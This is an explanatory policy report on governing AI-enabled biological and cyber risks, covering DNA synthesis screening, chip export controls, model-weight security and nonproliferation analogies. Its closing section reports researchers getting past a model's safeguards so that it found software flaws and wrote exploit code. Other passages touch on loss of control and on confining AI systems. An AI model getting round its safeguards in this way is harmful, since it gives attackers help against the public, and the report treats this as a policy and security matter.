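The evidence that AI can do dangerous things is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. A model that breaks into a test network has done most of what a real intruder does. Advice about a virus is only useful to someone who can do the lab work, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. AISI's results on written instructions are more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone. Even so, analysts can point to a real hacking campaign that AI mostly carried out, but not to a well-documented biological equivalent.

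The evidence about deaths points just as clearly to biology as the greater danger. Natural pandemics have killed millions of people, and a contagious virus keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Defence is also slower. A software maker can send a fix to every customer the day it is ready, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. A government that ranks these dangers by how many people could die would therefore put biology first, even though AI has already done more in cyberattacks.

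## Arms-control and biosecurity organisations enter AI policy

Some of the organisations that warned governments about AI-assisted biological weapons had been simulating biological attacks for more than twenty years. In June 2001 a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, now the Center for Health Security, helped to run Dark Winter, an exercise in which former officials acted out the American response to a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, the former senator whose staff had investigated Aum Shinrikyo, played the president. That year he and the broadcaster Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington group that first worked on the problem of poorly guarded nuclear material and soon took on biological threats as well.

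These groups already knew the relevant officials, and AI mostly gave them a new reason to press for remedies they had recommended for years. In October 2023, days before Rishi Sunak's AI summit, NTI published a report on AI and the life sciences that drew on interviews with about 30 specialists. It called for protections inside AI tools, stricter checks when digital designs are turned into physical material, and an international forum. NTI then set up the forum, naming it the AIxBio Global Forum after the field's shorthand for AI combined with biology, to bring scientists, companies and officials together to work on shared norms.

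Two younger groups had dealt with AI from early on. SecureBio, co-founded by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, supplied tests, which the older groups could not. It wrote its virology exam with the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI that Dario Amodei signed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, works on both AI and biosecurity and advises the British government on extreme risks.

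### The Munich exercise

In February 2025 NTI ran a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of ministers, generals and diplomats. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis while the organisers give them news of it. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds. In the first, set in July 2026, a paralysing virus has infected almost 55,000 people in 13 countries, and scientists see signs that someone engineered it. In the second, four weeks later, nearly 10,000 people have died, and investigators trace the virus to an extremist group called KILL-9. By the third, set in August 2027, there have been more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, and a vaccine is only beginning to reach people.

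KILL-9, the group in the exercise, has money and trained virologists, hopes to bring about an apocalypse, and buys its supplies by posing as a biotechnology start-up. It resembles Aum Shinrikyo but has better scientists. Its members use biological design tools, specialised programs that predict and design biological molecules, and these matter more in the scenario than chatbots do. The exercise therefore dealt with trained people who use AI, rather than the beginners with chatbots whom politicians worried about in 2023. The published laboratory trials have left trained people out.

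The estimate of 60 million deaths came from a model of how the disease would spread. The modellers assumed that one in ten infected people would be unable to breathe unaided, that all of those without a ventilator would die, and that no vaccine would exist for 400 days. The figure shows how bad such a virus would be, but because the model does not include AI, the figure is not evidence about whether AI would help anyone make one.

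Fourteen people took part, with Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary who runs NTI, and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger as chairs. They included the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, the head of the German army's microbiology institute, a former White House counterterrorism official, and two people from China, one at Tsinghua University and one at Concordia AI, which works on AI safety. Two came from Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, and none came from a company that builds frontier models.

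The participants judged the scenario plausible, and none wanted to wait and see. This is some evidence that experienced people find such a scenario believable, though NTI had written it and chosen the participants. They disagreed about how much AI would help, and whom. Several said that AI would not remove the need for materials and tacit knowledge. One doubted that states would need AI's help, since they can already hire experts. Another thought that AI might favour attack in the hands of terrorists and defence in the hands of governments, which can use it to spot outbreaks and develop vaccines.

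They thought existing institutions, including the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, were too slow and had too little technical knowledge to cope. But they had little interest in new treaties, and preferred an international forum where governments could compare threats and agree on danger signs.

The most useful part of the exercise may be the participants' ratings of ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools. They liked managed access best, where users must show who they are and why they need a tool, with stricter checks for more powerful tools. They also favoured incentives, such as making research grants depend on good security. They saw value in tools that check their own output for dangerous designs, though one participant said that the current checks "aren't very good". Several saw codes of conduct as "security theater", and the group was divided on international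 punishment. Controls on training data ranked last. Most participants would have rejected them or limited them to narrow cases, because so much biological data is already public. Soice and colleagues had recommended a version of these controls for chatbots in 2023.

NTI's writers, not the participants, then made four recommendations. Governments, companies and philanthropists should fund research on guardrails, and national AI safety institutes should cover biology. Scientists and security agencies should use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines. Countries should work through a global platform, and the writers suggested NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum.

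None of the findings or recommendations concerns an AI system that acts against its users' wishes. The participants came close to the subject once, when they imagined a user who tells a language model what he wants and leaves it to direct design tools and robotic laboratories with "minimal human involvement or oversight". An AI safety researcher might have asked what happens if the model pursues something else, but the participants treated the arrangement as a way for a less skilled attacker to succeed.

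### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The participants in Munich praised the DNA industry as an example of a technical community that had set its own rules, although two of the fourteen worked in it. Laboratories buy custom DNA from companies that build it from a text file. To screen an order, the company compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. An attacker with help from an AI model still needs physical material, so biosecurity specialists regard these companies as a chokepoint.

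The idea of screening orders for synthetic DNA is much older than the worry about AI. Companies and scientists took the first steps after poliovirus was synthesised in a laboratory in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Within a few years, private groups had written screening software that companies could choose to use. The US Department of Health and Human Services drafted voluntary guidance in 2009, received 22 comments on it and published the final version in 2010 as *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*.

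Voluntary screening of DNA orders put careful companies at a disadvantage against careless ones. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that DNA kept getting cheaper but screening did not, because any order that comes close to a match takes up a highly paid employee's time. She wanted the government to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that follow the guidelines, which would make screening a selling point. Jason Gammack, who works in the industry, makes the same complaint in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and asks Congress to regulate companies like his own.

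There was evidence that suppliers' voluntary screening was unreliable. Esvelt's team, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus with 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them.

Gronvall's proposal became policy through an order about AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write screening standards, and OSTP presented the resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding may buy DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, only from suppliers that follow the framework. The Center for Health Security wrote a guide for affected companies, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic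 Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, which listed six actions they had to take from 26 April 2025.

By then Donald Trump had revoked Biden's AI order. The framework remained in place, but on 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. They took a year and a half, and in the meantime companies were unsure what to do. Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October 2026 companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list, and that the promised guidance on how to do so had not appeared.

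Support for a stronger rule grew during the delay. In January 2026 the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make the Commerce Department require every DNA supplier to screen orders, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, former security officials and DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter asking Congress for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies also had a self-interested reason to sign, because screening places part of the burden of preventing an attack on DNA suppliers.

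The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it works:

- Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences, approve the screening software and test suppliers with mock attacks.
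- Desktop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised.
- Screeners must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its main gap is that it applies only to people who take federal money. A private company, or a group posing as one, like KILL-9, can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI wants Congress to merge Cotton's bill with a similar one in the House of Representatives and cover every supplier.

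A Chinese science newspaper summarised reactions that *Science* had collected from biosecurity experts (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Esvelt welcomed the policy and said it would make misuse harder, but he thought some of its wording vague and warned that a determined buyer could split an order among several suppliers. Gronvall pointed out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover existing desktop machines or ways of altering organisms without made-to-order DNA. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the funds to do so much so quickly.

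Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the measure's progress to security concerns that both parties share, an industry that wants binding rules, and a series of biosecurity incidents. She also expects foreign suppliers to adopt American standards to keep American customers, which could spread screening without a treaty. It probably also helped that supporters did not have to agree on how much AI assists an attacker, since someone who thinks the uplift is negligible can support screening because of Aum Shinrikyo alone.

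Campaigners now set measurable targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for public information to stay vague enough that an attacker can't tell which suppliers are lax. This makes outside scrutiny harder, because journalists and legislators can't tell either.

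### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The United States concentrated on stopping bad orders, while in October 2026 the British government backed a laboratory that will use AI for defence. The AI Biosecurity Lab is to be an independent non-profit that starts by working to detect new biological threats early and speed up vaccines and treatments. It is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the government announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

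The companies are contributing in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing, credits for using its models and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The value of these contributions depends on the companies' own prices. The arrangement also means that a body meant to protect the public from AI-enabled disease will rely on companies whose products are part of the concern. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI.

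The lab prepares for biological threats and does not deal with loss of control. In the same package, the government gave a further £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for both dangers.

### Who paid

Severance and colleagues write that the Munich exercise "would not have been possible" without Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had a programme on pandemics long before ChatGPT and gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017. It has also spent heavily on research into AI systems that might escape human control. Because it funded both, some people asked whether money from donors who feared an AI takeover had steered the debate about bioterrorism.

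In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network prioritised distant catastrophes over present harms such as discrimination, and that the strict rules it favoured might benefit the large AI companies it had ties to. In December Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the Biden executive order that introduced DNA screening.

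Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and says it doesn't direct its fellows' work. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told his staff that government departments asked for its analysis of catastrophic AI risk. The Federation of American Scientists, whose AI work the Future of Life Institute funds, publishes a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the funder's. These answers are fair, but they don't address the subtler influence donors have by deciding which subjects get a conference and a report, even if they never edit the work.

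In November 2023 a writer using the name 1a3orn criticised the evidence on bioterrorism in a post on the forum LessWrong. The post was about a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had argued that the most capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn checked the paper's references on bioterrorism and concluded that none gave good support. The strongest rested on Anthropic's unpublished study, and Open Philanthropy had funded much of the rest. One of the references was a new exercise by Esvelt's group at MIT, in which volunteers questioned an open-weight model with its protections removed. Like the earlier classroom exercise, it had no comparison group using only the internet.

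The MIT group revised its paper after online criticism to stress that it was concerned with future models, and added "future" to the title. The critics were right about the state of the evidence in 2023. RAND's controlled study of January 2024, which found no clear benefit from AI, was a better answer to them. RAND would probably not have rushed to publish that result if it had wanted to please a donor alarmed about bioterrorism.

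Donor funding probably explains why NTI could take fourteen senior people through a fictional pandemic. It explains much less about DNA screening, which officials and scientists wanted years earlier and which a Republican administration has now made stricter. The Munich report never mentions loss of control, which is consistent with the suspicion that donors used biosecurity as respectable cover for their fear of AI takeover, but equally consistent with donors simply being afraid of pandemics.

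### Where these groups did discuss loss of control

Human control of machines was the older subject for arms-control specialists. In early 2023 the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that publishes *Arms Control Today*, released a report by Michael Klare on new military technologies. One of Klare's main worries was that automated systems would speed up wartime decisions until commanders could no longer stop a war from escalating. This is a fear of losing control, but to weapon systems that do their job too quickly rather than to machines with goals of their own.

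Misuse competed with military AI for diplomats' attention. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article in the Association's journal, Pan and Cheng (2025) complain that international talks had dealt mostly with military uses, such as automated control of nuclear weapons, and neglected terrorists using downloaded models. They doubt that nuclear-style verification can address that threat, so they propose treating it like pollution, with a global tax on AI developers that rises with each model's assessed contribution to CBRN risk, and credits for companies that build tools to detect weapons programmes. They also want governments to declare that Resolution 1540 already obliges them to act on AI. The tax would need a reliable measure of each model's danger, and Pan and Cheng admit that the risks may be hard to measure exactly. They do not discuss AI systems that cause harm without a malicious user.

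In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience urged the British government to collect reports of AI incidents, as aviation authorities do with near misses. Such a register would record serious failures whether a criminal or the AI system itself had caused them.

The Federation of American Scientists offers the clearest comparison because it published two reports within five months, both funded by the Future of Life Institute. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) came out of a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. It concentrates on deliberate misuse and accidental release, and its options for government, which include DNA screening and rapid testing of each new model for uplift, address those two dangers. One participant complained that the research guiding policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models built in 2022.

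In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists covered AI and global security as a whole, and it treated loss of control as a separate topic. It advises policymakers to ask first, about any proposal, whether the "relevant actor" is a person, a person working with AI, or the AI system. Both reports had the same funder, so they most likely differ because of their subjects. The biosecurity specialists had met to discuss germs, and they talked about the people who might spread them.

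## Nonproliferation tools carried over to AI

Many arms-control specialists who took up AI proposed reusing the tools they already had. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and found that nuclear models are especially common in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. The proposals borrow from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, exporters' clubs and the rules for guarding dangerous material. Export control on materials is the only borrowed tool that governments have used forcefully and for years.

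| Tool for weapons | Counterpart for AI | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for uranium, chemical ingredients and germs | Export licences for advanced chips | In force in the United States since October 2022, with many changes |
| Guards, locks and vetted staff | Security for model weights | Mostly companies' own standards |
| Licences for sharing sensitive technology | Export licences for model weights | US rule of January 2025, never enforced and now repealed |
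| A "significant quantity" of nuclear material | A threshold for the computing used in training | In EU law; the US federal version lasted from 2023 to 2025 |
| IAEA inspections | An "IAEA for AI", and chips that report on their own use | Proposals, though some monitoring is already possible |
| Suppliers' clubs | Agreements among countries that make chips and chipmaking machines | Some parallel controls since 2023, but no standing club |

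### Chips in place of uranium

Exporting countries license enriched uranium, plutonium and the equipment that produces them. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, coordinates similar controls on chemical weapons ingredients and dangerous germs. Advanced chips are the nearest thing to uranium in AI. Developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item on one Nuclear Suppliers Group list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By that measure, chips are a better chokepoint than nuclear equipment.

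In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported at the time. BIS tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to customers in China.

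The rules then both tightened and loosened within a year. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China and replaced it with case-by-case review. The Federal Register lists the conditions, including that a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half of what it ships to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely.

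In November BIS introduced controls aimed at rented computing. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and linked data centres count as one. Suppliers must ask about the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

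BIS maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. Controls on a physical object have thus partly become controls on a service. Nuclear exporters rarely had to consider this, because enriched uranium cannot be used remotely.

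### Guarding and licensing model weights

Operators of nuclear sites plan their defences around a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a site must be able to stop. RAND researchers took a similar approach to model weights in 2024. They defined five security levels according to the thief each should stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets;
3. cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees;
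4. ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers;
5. the operations to which those states give top priority.

When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no company had reached the third level. Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and said the new measures should stop most criminal groups but not a state that specifically targeted the company. Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached, because publishing the details of its security would help thieves.

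Governments also license knowledge. An American company may need permission from the Department of Energy to share nuclear technology with foreigners, even if it ships no equipment. The closest equivalent for AI was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and for the first time it required licences to export model weights. The weights requirement covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it exempted those whose weights anyone could download. An American company would have needed a licence to store covered weights in many foreign data centres.

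Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text, including the control on weights, remained in the regulations until BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. Licences for weights were therefore never tested in practice. In June 2026 the government issued a narrower order on access to two named Anthropic models.

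### Significant quantities and computing thresholds

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors plan their checks to notice in time if that much goes missing.

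The AI version of a nonproliferation threshold counts the calculations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. He would prefer that governments judge a model's abilities directly, but developers often discover those only after training, while they can estimate the amount of computing beforehand.

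Passing the threshold means that regulators should look more closely, not that the model is dangerous. The threshold also becomes outdated as developers use more computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computing used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months. If that continues, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today will be about a tenth of what the largest model uses in under two years. Regulators also have to rely on the developer's own figure. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up any independent technical means of checking it.

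### An IAEA for AI

Several writers have proposed an international agency to do that checking, but none exists. Belfield's version would grow out of the network of government institutes that test AI models. Its members would first run tests together, then agree on standards, then monitor compliance and try out audits of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help countries benefit from the technology. A second treaty, modelled on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty but offering chips instead of civil nuclear power, would let a country import the best chips only if the agency had approved its regulation of AI. Belfield thinks building these institutions could take decades.

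Inspectors would need instruments as well as authority. Ansari rates 20 technical methods by how close they are to use. Some are available now. Cloud companies record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large data centre. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their training.

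The methods that a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that count their own calculations in a way the owner can't falsify would take one and a half to four years to develop and about four more to spread widely. If developers had started at the end of 2026, inspectors could have started relying on these chips sometime between 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks the chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves a trace. IAEA seals work the same way, since a thief can break one but an inspector will see that it was broken.

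Counting chips would still miss some of the research that improves AI. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half the new techniques behind two leading models. He therefore considers inspecting the research itself, drawing on several industries and weapons treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has done so. American nuclear power plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978.

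Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about loss of control, and writes about verifying a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a "pause button" that would stop training above a computing limit, and cites the nuclear and chemical treaties as models. These writers apply tools that governments built to stop the spread of weapons to loss of control, since inspectors would need much the same instruments for either purpose. The tools would have to do much more, however, because a state evading a ban on AI development is a far more capable opponent than a terrorist group trying to obtain a copy.

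### Suppliers' clubs

Export controls fail if a buyer can go to another country, so supplier countries coordinate through clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The supply of AI chips depends mainly on a few countries. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, Japan supplies other essential equipment, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the best chips. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on chipmaking machines that partly matched the American ones. Governments negotiated these controls and put them into national law without a standing club or a common list. The existing forum for such goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls there.

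Hatz describes a more formal plan by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold chips from countries that refused to take part. Hatz notes the usual complaint that such clubs divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that must ask for it.

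A similar division already exists in the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, defends a version of it for autonomous weapons. He thinks governments rarely agree to arms control that limits the most powerful states, so he would let a few states develop the weapons and rely on them to stop others, which would receive security guarantees in return. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a cautionary example. The United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it saw an attempt to lock in American superiority. RAND researchers whose work Hatz reviews argue that the treaty became possible only later, when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping third countries from getting nuclear weapons.

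### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the fullest attempt to fit these tools together. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They start from the claim that the United States and China are already vulnerable to each other, and propose three lines of policy: deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation towards "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), and competitiveness, which includes making chips at home.

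"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a deterrence theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, if one state races to build a superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether it controls the system or loses control of it. They would therefore probably sabotage the project by spying, hacking or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from trying.

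Hendrycks and colleagues keep nonproliferation apart from deterrence because the two work on different parts of a threat. Security analysts multiply intent by capability, and deterrence reduces intent. A government with cities, data centres and a future to protect can be frightened out of an attack. Terrorists are less predictable, so the safer course is to deny them the capability. The plan does this in three ways:

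- **Compute security** means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, owners would report each resale or move, and officials would visit to check. Chips could also confirm their own location by timing signals to known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.
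- **Information security** means stopping the theft or leak of model weights.
- **AI security** means building models that refuse dangerous requests, checking who the customers are, and having governments test the protections. Developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

The separation shapes how Hendrycks and colleagues would secure model weights. They want companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal staff, which is roughly RAND's third security level, but they call it implausible to keep out the most capable states. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, they write, and expelling them would give rivals their skills. Moving the remaining researchers to a secret site would also look like a bid for dominance and invite sabotage. They worry more about the public release of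 weights, which nobody can reverse, and propose an international ban on releasing models that match expert virologists.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure poorly guarded Soviet weapons and uranium through a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar cooperation with China. They think Washington should encourage Beijing to keep track of its own AI chips, since neither government gains if terrorists acquire them.

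Most of the nonproliferation proposals would make sense even to a government that doubted the deterrence theory, except the decision not to defend model weights against China. If mutual sabotage doesn't restrain the great powers, a stolen model could give a rival a decisive advantage, and the case for RAND's higher security levels becomes much stronger.

Hendrycks and colleagues address loss of control under all three of their policies. Nonproliferation covers terrorism and the case of a person who deliberately releases a dangerous AI system. Deterrence mainly covers the danger that automated AI research runs out of control, although their AI security measures also include monitoring and confining such systems. Competitiveness covers gradual dependence on AI. Their nonproliferation policy is therefore mostly about people with bad intentions, as nonproliferation was for uranium.

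### Terrorists or China

The same tools can help keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and keep the United States ahead of China. Officials often defend both aims on national security grounds, but the chip rules are mostly about China. BIS (2023) said its revised rules would further restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. The AI Diffusion Rule was closer to the first aim, since BIS presented it as a way to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

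The size of the November 2026 limit also fits the second aim better. At their theoretical top speed, 750 H100 chips perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so they would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations and more than four years to reach 10²⁶. The limit makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented chips. It does not hinder a terrorist group that wants to run a model someone else has trained, since a single server with eight such chips can run many open-weight models. The January 2026 cap also fits the aim of staying ahead, because a government with that aim might sell its rival half as many chips as it keeps, while no government would sell a rival plutonium on those terms.

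The two aims overlap. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iran, North Korea, Libya and Afghanistan among the restricted countries, along with China, so one licensing system covers both a great-power rival and the smaller hostile states that Hendrycks and colleagues call rogue. If fewer companies could train dangerous models, there would also be fewer that might release or lose one.

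The aim of keeping AI models from terrorists conflicts with the aim of holding China back when Washington needs Beijing's help. China would have to guard its own chips and weights, and trust American motives for asking. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Six months earlier the Treasury, under Bessent, had announced talks with China about non-state actors. During the Cold War, the superpowers competed in nuclear weapons and still cooperated to stop others acquiring them. But Chinese officials who remember the Baruch Plan could reasonably suspect that the effort against terrorists is a cover for holding China back. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who carefully separate rivals from rogue actors, use a buyer in Singapore diverting chips to China as their example of smuggling.

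## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls by name to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Earlier controls had covered chips, and the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have covered model weights. The June order restricted who could use the two models, whose weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The order is also the closest thing so far to a practical test of AI nonproliferation.

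### A voluntary scheme, then a compulsory letter

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for vetting new models. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may consult officials about who those partners should be. The tests measure only hacking ability, so a tendency to act outside its operators' direction would not by itself make a model covered.

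Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, that draft allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed text states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

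Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had strong protections against use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

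At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It needed a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving it to any "foreign person", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, as Bloomberg reported in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

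### What officials feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no technical details. The immediate cause of the order was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. They had found a way around Fable 5's protections that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

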